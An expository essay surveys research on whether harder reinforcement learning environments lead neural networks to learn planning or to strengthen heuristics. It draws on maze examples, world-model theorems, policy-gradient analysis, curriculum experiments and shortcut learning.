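# Do harder training environments make neural networks plan, or do they strengthen heuristics?

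## Planning, heuristics and what makes an environment hard

Reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. The network chooses actions in an environment, usually a game or a simulation, and an algorithm adjusts it so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. A network that succeeds this way may have learned to plan, which means forming possible sequences of future actions, judging where each would lead, and acting on the result. Or it may have learned heuristics, which are rules that pick an action from features of the present situation without working out what follows. Some researchers expect that sufficiently hard training tasks will produce planning, even if nobody teaches the network the intermediate steps, while others expect harder tasks to strengthen the heuristics the network already has.

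Training scores can't show whether a network plans or relies on heuristics, because a planner and a good set of heuristics can score alike in training. The difference tends to show in unfamiliar situations. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) built navigation agents with both a reactive policy, which maps an observation straight to an action, and a planner, which computes a sequence of moves first. The reactive policy is fast and works well in the kinds of layout it trained on, but it may do badly elsewhere. The planner finds good moves from any position but takes longer. A separate controller learned when to use each, and planning was worth the extra time mainly in situations outside the agent's experience. When Labiosa and Hanna trained the reactive policy further to copy the planner's moves, the controller shifted toward using the reactive policy.

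### Two definitions of planning

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) defines a plan as a sequence of potential future actions. Under its definition, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide its actions. An agent that forms a plan and then ignores it is not planning, nor is one that follows the first plan it forms without predicting the consequences. The definition covers only planning at the moment of decision, and excludes "background planning", in which an algorithm uses a model of the environment during training to improve a policy that may then act without looking ahead.

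Definitions of planning in reinforcement learning have usually required an explicit world model, a component built in to predict what an action will lead to. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, has one and runs a tree search over it. Bush and colleagues require only that the agent predict consequences somehow. Their definition therefore includes a network built without a model or a search procedure, provided it does the equivalent work in its own activations (latent planning). It also includes bad planners, since an agent that looks two moves ahead and judges poorly still meets all three conditions. It excludes a network that has only stored the right move for every position, however well it plays.

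Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, had instead taken a behaviorist approach. They argued that an agent that can plan should generalize relatively easily across an enormous number of possible layouts, learn from fairly little data, and do better when it gets extra time to think. They measured the last property by making the agent stand still for a few steps at the start while its network kept computing. Researchers now call these thinking steps. As part of their case for ignoring the mechanism, they asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a deep network that had learned from examples to imitate a planner almost perfectly.

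A network that imitates a planner can meet the behavioral definition. Under Bush and colleagues' definition, whether it counts as planning depends on how it produces the imitation, which cannot be determined from its scores. They examined the same type of agent because something other than planning might have produced its planning-like behavior. Their definition is more useful for studying what difficulty changes inside a network, but it takes much more work to apply because it requires examining the network's internals.

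### A maze with a U-shaped wall

Suppose an agent on a grid starts at (0, 0) and its goal is at (8, 0), eight squares to the east. The agent's only rule is to step onto a free neighboring square that is closer to the goal, counting distance in moves and ignoring walls. In an open room, this rule gets the agent to the goal in eight steps, the fewest possible.

Now suppose a U-shaped wall stands in the way, with its open side facing the agent: a back wall at x = 5 runs from y = −2 to y = 2, and two arms extend west to x = 3. The agent walks four steps into the pocket, to (4, 0), and never leaves, because that square is four moves from the goal if the wall is ignored and every free neighboring square is five. A planner with a map would try out sequences of moves before taking any. The sequences that run straight east end at the wall, but one that passes around the upper arm reaches the goal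 in 14 moves from the start.

The agent can also get around the wall with a patch to its rule of stepping toward the goal. When a wall blocks the way, the agent stores its current distance to the goal, turns left, and follows the wall, keeping it on its right, until it is closer to the goal than the stored distance. Then it goes back to stepping toward the goal. From (4, 0) this takes the agent out of the pocket, around the upper arm and down behind the back wall to (6, 1), where it leaves the wall with three moves left. The whole trip takes 18 moves, four more than the best route, and the agent never compares possible futures. The same patch also works for deeper pockets and many other shapes of wall.

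The patched agent also does fairly well on the behavioral tests. Its rule carries over to layouts it has never seen and requires very little learning. Only thinking steps show that it isn't planning, because a wall follower that stands still for five steps then does exactly what it would have done without the pause.

Without the stored distance, the agent would step aside to (4, 1), find that (4, 0) is closer to the goal, step back, and repeat this forever. *When Remembering and Planning are Worth it* (Madani, Burns and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with hand-built agents that look for food on a grid. One agent alternated between five steps toward the food and five random steps, but it kept returning to the same dead ends and never finished.

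Better rules for getting unstuck closed most of the gap between greedy heuristics and planning. On 15-by-15 grids with barriers on 30% of the squares, an agent that headed for the food and wandered at random when stuck, for longer each time, needed 200 steps on average. An agent that instead moved to the squares it had visited least that day needed 99. An agent that built a map from memory and planned on it needed 80, and the medians for these last two were close, at 33 and 35. The comparison is imperfect because the first two agents could smell the direction of the food, while the planner had to find it first. Without the first day or so of searching, the planner's average fell to 50. People also wrote all of these strategies by hand, so the results measure how well each one performs but not which one training would find.

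### Five kinds of difficulty

"Harder" can mean at least five things: longer lookahead, more variety, more options, irreversible mistakes, or more noise. They don't all favor planning.

Lookahead is the number of future steps an agent must consider to choose the right action now, which is different from the length of the task. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) analyzed every state of 155 environments from standard benchmarks, with episodes of 10 to 200 steps. For each action, they computed the average reward that would follow if the agent took it and then moved purely at random. In about two-thirds of the environments, always taking the action with the highest such value was optimal, so an agent that has these values needs no search. PPO, a popular training algorithm, found an optimal policy within five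 million steps in 80 of the 104 environments with this property and 15 of the 51 without it. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) reports that more than half of the environments could still be approximately solved this way when they sometimes repeated the agent's previous action by chance.

The U-shaped wall illustrates this. A random walker deep in the pocket takes longer on average to reach the goal than one at the mouth, because it has to get out first. An agent using stored values based on those times would therefore get out of the pocket by looking only one step ahead. But those values are specific to that wall and would be wrong if it moved.

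Variety is the number of different situations the agent must handle. With enough variety, memorized values and routes stop working, but a general rule may still work. *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues, 2023) showed that many classic planning domains have simple policies that work for any number of objects. One example is Blocks World, in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks.

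A harsher environment also doesn't always reward planning more. In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) simulated prey that had to get past a predator to reach safety. Prey acting from habit replayed whole routes that had worked before. They survived about as often as prey that planned in both open and densely cluttered habitats, even though dense clutter lowered the survival rate. Planning had a clear advantage only at intermediate levels of clutter, where the right route depended on what the predator did. The habits were also less flexible than most heuristics because the prey could not change course once it had set off, so the experiment, if anything, overstates the advantage of planning.

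More options at each step directly enlarge a planner's search. With four possible moves, the 14-step route around the U is one of $4^{14}$, or about 268 million, sequences of that length. The wall follower doesn't search these sequences. Mugan and MacIver's planning prey could simulate 5,000 states, enough to look about six moves ahead, but safety was at least fourteen moves away.

Following a wrong rule does more harm when mistakes are irreversible. In the maze, a bad turn adds some extra steps. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them, a bad push can make the level unsolvable. Heuristics can prevent some of these mistakes. For example, the agent can follow the rule "never push a box into a corner that isn't a target" just by looking at the board. Other mistakes are harder to spot this way. Pushing a box along a corridor may block the agent's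 only route to the side it has to push from next, and whether it does depends on the layout and on the moves still to come.

Noise can favor the heuristic. In the foraging experiments of Madani and colleagues, longer distances and more barriers increased the planner's advantage over the greedy agent that wandered when stuck. The advantage reached more than thirtyfold when the agents' movements were exact. Random slips in movement shrank it, and with enough of them the greedy agent did better. The planner tracked its position by counting its own steps, so each slip made its map less accurate.

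These factors can also hide each other's effects. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) measured which features of a puzzle best predicted how far AI models got. Across all the puzzles, the length of the shortest solution was the best predictor, accounting for 17% of the variance in progress, compared with 12% for the number of gates. Among puzzles solvable in 45 actions or fewer, length accounted for about 1% and the number of gates for about 26%. Experimenters who report training a network on "harder" levels therefore need to specify which feature made the levels harder, and over what range.

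### What a compact rule cannot absorb

Some tasks can't be solved by compact rules, even in principle. Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, built environments based on 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false settings for a set of variables that satisfy a list of three-part conditions. It is easy to check a proposed setting but, as far as anyone knows, very hard in the worst case to find one that works. A small, shallow network can represent the environments' rules, meaning what each action does and what it earns. Representing the best action in every state, however, is NP-complete, and given standard conjectures about computation, no network can do it with a fixed number of layers and a size that grows only polynomially with the problem. Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and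 Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, had already proved that in some environments with simple rules, shallow circuits must be exponentially large to represent the values of actions.

Sokoban is probably a natural case of an environment that requires long lookahead, varies without limit and has no shortcut. Mao and colleagues argue that networks of fixed size likely cannot solve it in general. So in such environments, the amount of computation has to grow with the problem, and search is the obvious way to do this.

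The theorems are weaker evidence that harder environments produce planning than they may appear. They concern optimal play on ever larger problems, while experiments use boards of bounded size and count a level as solved even if the solution isn't optimal. A heuristic that is right 95% of the time is consistent with the theorems. Search may also take exponentially long in the worst case. And a proof that no compact rule is perfect doesn't show that training will find a search procedure, because training could stop at an imperfect rule.

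### Training signals, probes and interventions

If planning appears, its cause depends on what the training supplied. In model-free training, the agent gets no explicit model of its environment and no search procedure. In the version that Guez and colleagues used, the network outputs action probabilities and an estimate of future reward, and the algorithm makes an action more likely when the reward exceeds the estimate and less likely when it falls short. The network may still develop its own world model, because "model-free" describes only what the designers provided.

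Outcome-only training uses a signal that depends solely on the final answer or task success, such as whether the agent reached the goal. Intermediate supervision adds a signal on quantities computed along the way, such as the agent's position or the next squares on the correct route. A maze network that learned to plan with intermediate supervision is poor evidence that difficulty made it plan, because the added signal taught it components of planning directly.

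Researchers study what a network computes by training probes, simple classifiers that predict a given quantity from the network's activations. Bush and colleagues trained probes on a Sokoban agent to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it and, if so, from which direction it would first do so. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw image of the board. If those probes did equally well, the results would be no evidence of what the network computes. Even a successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information, and the agent may not use it.

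Interventions test whether a network uses the information that a probe detects. The experimenter changes the activations and checks whether behavior changes as predicted. Bush and colleagues added the probe's direction for "never steps here" to the squares of a short route, along with a nudge toward a longer one, to see whether the agent would take the longer route. They used random directions of similar size as the control.

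### Robustness gains and capability gains

A better score can also reflect either a robustness gain, which comes from applying the same method more reliably or in more conditions, or a capability gain, which comes from solving tasks that the earlier method could not solve at all. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026), a study of language-model agents that operate websites, draws a similar distinction before testing any planner. It runs an agent without a planning module five times with each of five language models, then focuses on the tasks that this agent consistently fails, because success on the other tasks reveals little about whether planning adds an ability.

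In the maze, a wall follower makes a robustness gain if it used to lose the wall at some corners and no longer does. The greedy agent makes a capability gain when it acquires the wall-following patch, because it can then escape pockets that used to trap it forever, but it still does not plan.

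## The case that hard enough tasks make networks plan

A network can store the route through a maze that never changes, but it needs something more general if the maze is new every time. The case for emergent planning starts from this difference. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) worked out when training should favor a network that searches for its answers over one that stores them.

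### Storing answers or searching for them

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Planning algorithms are optimizers in this sense, and so are training algorithms, which search through possible networks. Optimization can therefore happen during training, which tunes rules for every situation the network will meet, or while the network runs, when it only has to find a good action for its current situation.

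They measure this work in bits, with one bit for each halving of the set of remaining candidates. Suppose an environment has $N$ instances, such as mazes, and each needs a completely different policy. Training has $P$ bits to spend. Building a network that can do $x$ bits of search at run time costs $f(x)$ of them, and training spreads the rest evenly over the instances. Each instance then receives

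$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits in total. The search term isn't divided by $N$, because the network can direct all of its search at whichever maze it is in.

In an invented example, $P$ is 10,000 bits, and a network needs 2,000 of them to do 20 bits of search per maze. With 10 mazes, each maze gets 1,000 bits without search and 820 with it, so tuned rules do better. With 1,000 mazes, each gets 10 bits without search and 28 with it, so search does better. The two approaches tie at $f(x)/x = 2{,}000/20 = 100$ mazes. This number doesn't depend on $P$, so in this model the better approach depends on how many different mazes there are, not on how long training runs.

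The argument depends heavily on the assumption that each instance needs its own policy. The wall follower handles many mazes with one rule, so for that agent they are closer to a single instance. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of $N$ is vague, because environments can differ in their details but share the same high-level features. They also call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. The model favors search only when the environments are too varied for any shared rule to handle.

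Hubinger and colleagues' compression argument can apply even without much variety in training. Training tends to favor simple networks, and a search procedure can be a short description of a complicated policy. A list of every turn through a maze gets longer as the maze grows, while a procedure for finding a path through any maze stays the same length. If training favors short descriptions strongly enough, a network trained on a single long maze might learn to solve all mazes. They expect the effect to be strongest in tasks whose details vary widely but whose high-level structure stays the same. In chess and Go, for example, the same kind of tree search works in every position.

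But a heuristic can be even shorter to describe than search. For example, keeping one hand on the wall always leads to the exit in a maze without loops. Pressure toward short descriptions is therefore a good reason to expect a network to do something other than memorize, but a weaker reason to expect it to plan.

### When training should favor search

Hubinger and colleagues attach conditions to their argument. Training must be able to reach a search procedure through small changes that mostly improve performance, but much of the procedure may need to be in place before it helps at all. The network must also have enough capacity to represent the procedure. For example, a table that learns the right output for each input separately cannot search, however varied its training.

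Memory helps a network plan, because carrying results from one step to the next gives it more time to finish a computation. A penalty on computing time discourages search, because it favors heuristics learned during training. By this argument, a task that demands faster reactions makes planning less likely, even though it is harder in one sense.

For many of the models of 2019, developers spent far more computation on training than on running the model. Hubinger and colleagues thought this generally favored "a network of highly-tuned heuristics", and they expected learned search mainly in more advanced systems.

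### A theorem about agents that succeed

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked what must be true of an agent that succeeds at many multi-step goals, however it came to do so. Their environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent sees the full state, the probabilities of outcomes never change, and every state can be reached from every other. Given the same goal and history, the agent always picks the same action. They define a world model as estimates of how likely each action in each state is to lead to each possible next state.

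A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. The agent must meet each sub-goal now, at the next step, or eventually. Goal depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. "Clean the kitchen, then clean the living room, then return to the charger" has depth three, however far apart the rooms are.

The agent must also satisfy a regret bound. For every goal up to depth $n$, its probability of success must be at least $(1-\delta)$ times the highest probability any agent could achieve. If the best possible agent succeeds 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

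Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices reveal a world model. Suppose a sticky door opens 70% of the time when the agent pushes it, then swings shut. An experimenter gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways:

- press a red button, then push the door ten times and have it open at most $k$ times
- press a blue button, then push the door ten times and have it open more than $k$ times

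The agent can't influence the door, so only its choice of button matters. At $k = 6$, blue is the better choice, because the door opens more than six times with probability 65%. At $k = 7$, red is better, because the door opens at most seven times with probability 62%. The best possible agent therefore switches to red at 7, and dividing 7 by the ten pushes gives an estimate of 0.7. An agent with $\delta = 0.5$ could switch anywhere from 6 to 8. This goal has depth 21 because it has one sub-goal for pressing the button and two for each push, first pushing the door and then getting the right outcome.

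If an outcome's true probability is $p$ and the agent satisfies the regret bound up to depth $n$, the recovered estimate of $p$ is off by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The bound is loosest for an outcome that happens half the time. For such an outcome, it gives these maximum errors:

| Goal depth | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
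| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate at depth 1,001 must still have a fairly accurate model. But an agent may not need to know that a rare outcome is possible. For an outcome with a probability of 1%, the error bound at depth 101 and $\delta = 0.1$ is about 0.015, which is more than the probability itself.

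By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent optimizes only for the next step, its policy puts no bound on any of the probabilities of its actions' effects, even if the agent is optimal. In a world where all actions have the same effects, any pattern of choices would be optimal whatever the probabilities of those effects, so the probabilities can't be inferred from the choices.

An agent therefore needs a world model to succeed at goals with many parts. Goal depth counts those parts, not how many moves ahead the agent must look. "Eventually reach the exit" has depth one even if the exit is 14 moves away behind a U-shaped wall, and at depth one the theorem gives no useful bound. The same is true of "get all the boxes onto targets" in Sokoban. Sokoban also violates the assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other, because a box pushed into a corner stays there.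 The theorem therefore doesn't directly cover Sokoban agents, the kind in which researchers have looked hardest for planning.

Other researchers later relaxed several of the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to agents that don't see the full state and to agents that choose partly at random, provided $\delta$ is below one half for the latter. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, required agents to do well only on average, rather than on every goal. Nayebi also proved that if two histories call for opposite bets with high confidence, an agent that performs well must distinguish them in memory. An agent needs to learn only the distinctions that its tasks test, so making the tasks harder in other ways wouldn't force it to learn more.

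### Whether training gets that far

The theorem is about agents that already succeed, and a training run may never produce one. Training might stop at good heuristics, for instance, because a partly developed planner performs worse than they do. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if an agent is less than optimal and chooses its actions from the current state and goal alone, for any regret bound there is some deeper goal on which it fails. So such an agent can satisfy the theorem's premise only up to a limited depth.

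The reply is that, by the theorem, training that keeps improving success on deep goals must also produce a better world model, whatever the architecture. The premise is also less demanding than it looks, because the proof uses only $n$ goals for each transition. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues tested agents that failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee. They could still recover the transition probabilities from these agents. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000.

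However, those agents were designed to learn an explicit model and compute their policies from it. The experiment therefore shows that the recovery method works, but not that model-free training would produce a model to recover.

Lu and colleagues also offer a version of the theorem for agents with uneven abilities. It guarantees an accurate model only for transitions on which the agent passes a test, but its error bound is tighter. In one case at depth 100, the error is at most 0.67%, compared with 5.31% under the original bound. In a maze with 625 states, they put a key and a door at transitions where the agent had passed the test, and a pen and paper at transitions where it had failed. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but it often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. Partial success can therefore imply partial knowledge, which makes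 the theorem more relevant to real agents, but these results don't show how successful an agent a given training run will produce.

### A world model without planning

An agent can have a world model without planning with it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes three ways an agent can use knowledge of the world: planning with it at run time, practicing on simulated experience during training, or acting directly through a learned policy. Only the first meets the definition of planning used here.

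The goals in the proof don't require much planning either. Cifuentes shows that after the right first action, an agent can achieve them with the highest possible probability by moving at random, because it has unlimited time to get back to the door. The agent only has to work out which button to press.

A lookup table could even store those answers. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. Testing each combination with 100 attempts takes about 200,000 goals. A table would pass every test if it stored 200,000 first moves, plus 400 entries giving directions from any state to any other. The recovery procedure would extract an accurate world model from this table, although the table never compares possible futures.

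A policy can encode information about its environment without any planning. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) reports that an optimal policy for a single reward contains $n \log m$ bits of information about an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions. That is about 46 bits for 20 states and 5 actions. A list of the best action in each state contains all of this information.

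The best reply is that no table can cover every goal, since by Cifuentes's count the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. An agent that does well on goals it has never seen must work out a response from the goal's description and what it knows about the world, which is close to planning. This argument is good for agents that take arbitrary new instructions but weaker for an agent with one fixed goal. Even a new sequence of sub-goals may not need a plan if the agent can pursue them one at a time using stored directions.

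### Answers stored in the weights

If a task has a bounded length, training can in principle do all the computation in advance and store the results in the weights. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of tic-tac-toe, where following simple rules is enough for perfect play, so training doesn't favor a network that searches. The theorem doesn't rule out storing results in this way for longer tasks, because it constrains what an agent's policy encodes and not how the agent computes its actions.

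Enough variety in a task prevents a network from memorizing every solution. A 15-by-15 grid with 67 barriers, for example, has more than $10^{58}$ possible layouts, too many for any network to store a separate route for each. A network could still rely on a general rule such as wall following, so the case for planning also requires tasks on which such rules fail, and Sokoban is a plausible candidate.

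Even then, the architecture affects which solution is smallest. A short program can search for a long time by repeating a few instructions, while a network without loops needs separate layers for each round of the search. Hubinger and colleagues mention a speculative conjecture that the smallest circuit that solves a problem never works by search. If so, pressure toward small networks could favor stored heuristics on tasks of fixed size, even though pressure toward short programs favors search. A recurrent network is closer to the short program because it can apply the same weights repeatedly. The Sokoban agents in which researchers found planning were recurrent.

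## The case that difficulty strengthens the heuristics already there

Even if a network could implement a search procedure that scores higher than its heuristics, training still has to find it. In model-free training, the agent learns from its own attempts. On a hard task, those attempts contain many partly successful shortcuts and almost no successful plans, so training mostly reinforces the shortcuts. Researchers who expect training to strengthen heuristics argue that harder tasks make this imbalance worse.

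### What a policy-gradient update can strengthen

Policy-gradient methods, which include PPO and the algorithm Guez and colleagues used, change a network's weights in the direction that raises expected reward. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, give the standard form of the update:

$$\nabla_\theta V(s_0) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\big[A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

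Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$. $V(s_0)$ is the expected reward from the starting situation, and $\gamma$, a number below one, makes later rewards count for less. The advantage $A(s,a)$ is the expected reward after taking action $a$ in $s$, minus the average expected reward from $s$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages only over situations the agent reaches and actions it takes there.

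If the agent keeps a separate score for each action in each situation, training updates each score in proportion to the action's advantage times how often the agent takes it. An action with an advantage of 1 that the agent tries 0.1% of the time gets the same update as one with an advantage of 0.002 that it tries half the time. If the agent never reaches a reward, every advantage is zero and no score changes.

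Neural networks loosen this restriction somewhat. A network uses the same weights in every situation, so reinforcing an action in one situation can make similar actions more likely in others, including actions the agent has never tried. Lowering the probability of a failed action also raises the probability of the other actions. But neither effect favors a correct eight-step plan in particular.

### Eight correct choices

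Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for eight correct choices in a row, with four options each time. Random play succeeds once in $4^8$, or 65,536, episodes. If the task required only three correct choices, random play would succeed once in 64.

Suppose a simple behavior, such as pushing the nearest box onto a target, earns partial reward in 30% of episodes. Over the same 65,536 episodes, the agent receives that reward about 19,661 times. Even if each partial reward is only a tenth of the full reward, the total is about 1,966, compared with 1 for the full solution. Training therefore strengthens the simple behavior long before the agent has learned anything from the full solution.

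What happens next depends on how often the heuristic is wrong. Suppose training makes its preferred option 97% likely at every choice and leaves 1% for each of the other three:

| Choices on which the heuristic is wrong | How often the agent succeeds fully |
|---|---|
| None | 78% of episodes |
| One | once in 124 episodes |
| Two | once in about 12,000 |
| Three | once in about 1.2 million |
| All eight | once in $10^{16}$ |

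When the heuristic gets one or two choices wrong, the agent fully succeeds more often than it would by playing randomly, because the heuristic gets it most of the way. When three or more choices are wrong, the agent succeeds less often than it would by playing randomly. A strong heuristic can therefore help an agent solve tasks slightly harder than those it can already solve, while keeping it from solving much harder ones.

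Easier tasks also change the odds of success. Suppose the training set includes tasks that need only the last choice, the last two, and so on. An agent that makes each of the last seven choices correctly 90% of the time has only one left to learn and already succeeds in about one in eight episodes. In *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026), an agent trained on six increasingly complex grid worlds in turn reached the goal every time in the hardest one, while an agent trained only on the two hardest never reached it.

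In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result for a small, simplified language model. Given the shuffled links of two separate chains and a starting point, the model had to output the end of the chain containing that point. It could write out intermediate points, but the reward depended only on the final answer. If enough examples started near the end of a chain, the model learned to follow the links one by one, and the training time grew with the square of the chain's length. If every example started far from the end, the model stayed almost unchanged for a time that grew exponentially.

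The model in that second case still got plenty of reward. When it started far away, its wandering output ended on each of the two chains about equally often, so it was right about half the time whether or not it slightly favored following the links. On a hard task, a good tendency can therefore earn little or no extra reward, even when reward is common.

Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained an existing language model on systems of equations. Training only on problems of complexity 15 gave 52.9% accuracy at that level, while an even mix of complexities 1 to 15 gave 96.2%. A mix that stopped at 10 still gave 91.6%.

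Easy tasks don't help a network learn hard ones if they don't require the skills that the hard ones need. In a simulation from *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), easy problems contained only easy decisions, while hard problems contained four difficult ones. Standard training reached 99.1% accuracy on the easy problems and 0.0% on the hard ones. When the learner could use outside hints to find solutions, an average of 7.4 accepted successes per run was enough to start learning, and accuracy on the hard problems rose to 99.5%.

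Adding easy tasks can even limit a model's progress on hard ones. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) mixed easier mathematics problems with ones that a language model had failed in all 128 attempts. The model at first improved faster on the hard problems, but it leveled off below a model trained on the hard problems alone. Giving the model the start of a written solution helped more, because it could then earn reward by finishing the solution.

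### Local optima and flat regions

Training can also settle on a heuristic that is a local optimum, where every small change makes the policy worse even if a large change would improve it. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) gives an example with two states. The penalty is 1 per step for staying in the left state, zero for staying in the right state, and 2 for moving between them. The best policy is to go right and stay there, provided future penalties are given enough weight.

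However, this agent has only one adjustable number, its probability of choosing "right" in either state. If that probability is small, the agent occasionally moves right and then almost always comes straight back. Each trip brings a total penalty of 4 over two steps, compared with 2 for staying put. Training therefore lowers the probability to zero, although raising it to one would give the best possible policy. Going right helps only if the agent also stays there, just as imagining a sequence of moves helps only if the agent also evaluates the sequence and acts on the result.

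Bhandari and Russo prove that this kind of trap disappears in finite environments if the agent can adjust its policy separately in each state and training episodes start from every state. Networks share weights across states, and hard tasks usually start far from the reward, so this guarantee doesn't apply.

Training can stall in a flat region even if there is no local optimum. Agarwal and colleagues studied a chain in which one of four actions leads toward the only reward. If the agent takes that action less than a quarter of the time in every state, the gradient is at most $(1/3)^{H/4}$ for a long chain, where $H$ is approximately the chain's length. At $H = 600$, that is less than $10^{-71}$.

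Small environments can be difficult too. *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018) describes a 5-by-5 grid with a good reward in one corner and a better one in another. Even with exact gradients, which have no sampling noise, about 25% of random starting policies ended up at a suboptimal policy. That policy lay in a very flat region, and encouraging the agent to act more randomly created directions that improved the objective.

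But a plateau may be temporary. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) reports an experiment in which an agent chose among four options at each branch of a four-level tree. The agent began with a 7% chance of taking the best action and a 31% chance of taking each of the others. It made almost no progress for about seven million updates, then approached the best policy. If training had stopped after five million updates, the agent would have seemed to have settled on an inferior policy.

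These obstacles help explain why an agent trained on a harder task can learn an exception to its heuristic when the designers wanted it to learn to search. Suppose an agent that steps toward its goal solves 60% of mazes, and U-shaped walls account for 30 of the 40 points it loses. Learning "when blocked, follow the wall" changes its behavior in one recognizable situation and can increase its reward immediately. A search needs several parts, which may not increase reward until they work together. Once the agent has learned the exception, it solves 90% of the mazes, so a perfect search could add only 10 points instead of 40, and each further exception that works reduces that gain again.

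### Raising the difficulty too fast

Alignment researchers have discussed a similar problem in shard theory, which holds that reinforcement learning builds an agent's values from many situation-specific influences, or "shards". The forum post *Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters* argues that shards begin as bundles of heuristics. It says that if training becomes complex too quickly, it will either fail or be more likely to produce heuristics that are "better than nothing" but not the intended ones.

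One commenter objected that there may be no single "goldilocks" zone of difficulty with bad zones on either side. Another asked why excessive difficulty would teach wrong heuristics instead of just causing failure. The author replied with the example of a beginner who learns chess only by playing Stockfish, a very strong chess program, and gets a reward for each captured piece. The beginner learns to win pieces in the short term but not to win games.

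The example depends on the reward as well as the difficulty. If only wins counted, the beginner would never get a reward and would learn nothing. Against weaker opponents, capturing pieces would sometimes lead to wins, so a reward for winning could correct the habit of capturing them. Excessive difficulty therefore teaches the wrong heuristic when some easier behavior still earns reward. The objection about a single zone also seems right, since making tasks longer, more varied or noisier can affect learning in different ways.

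Experiments on language models test this more directly. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports on models rewarded for correct final answers to mathematics problems. Medium-difficulty problems helped most, and problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts helped least. When the experimenters trained a model on one problem at a time, some of the hard problems improved its accuracy on other problems, but many sharply reduced it. In one case, the model simply output "40" for a geometry problem that required several deductions, and training reinforced the guess because the answer was correct.

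*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern on problems that models struggled to learn. Even when the models answered correctly, their reasoning was often flawed, and its quality stayed low throughout training. A language model graded the reasoning, so the scores are approximate.

### Networks that learned the cues

Before these experiments, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of one problem. A network learns a rule that works on its usual examples, such as recognizing cows by the grass around them, and fails where the rule no longer holds. They also noted related effects in animal psychology and education, and suggested that shortcut learning may be common to all learning systems.

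In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022), Zhang, Li and colleagues tested whether a network capable of reasoning would learn to do it. In each problem, the network was given facts and if-then rules and had to decide whether a statement followed, which took up to six steps of deduction. The researchers first set the weights of BERT, an earlier language model, by hand so that it worked through the deductions layer by layer and solved every problem. Then they trained ordinary copies of BERT on 560,000 problems, divided equally by difficulty from zero to six steps.

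The trained networks scored almost perfectly on new problems from the same generator. But on six-step problems from a second generator, one network's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 57.3%, where guessing gives about 50%. It had learned cues such as the number of rules, because a statement is more likely to be provable when there are more rules. In the first generator's problems with 80 rules, the answer was "true" 92.7% of the time.

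Removing this cue from the training data raised accuracy on the second generator's six-step problems to 68.1%. A network trained on problems from both generators had high accuracy on each, but only 55.2% on six-step problems from a slightly altered version of the second. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that enriching the data further would make the network reason. Removing just three cues at once would have required generating at least 55 times as many problems.

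This is strong evidence that capacity and a mix of easy and hard problems aren't enough. It is weaker evidence about agents that learn by trial and error, because these networks learned from labeled answers and had to answer "true" or "false" immediately. A network can score very well by using a cue that predicts a yes-or-no answer, whereas an agent usually needs many correct moves to solve a Sokoban level.

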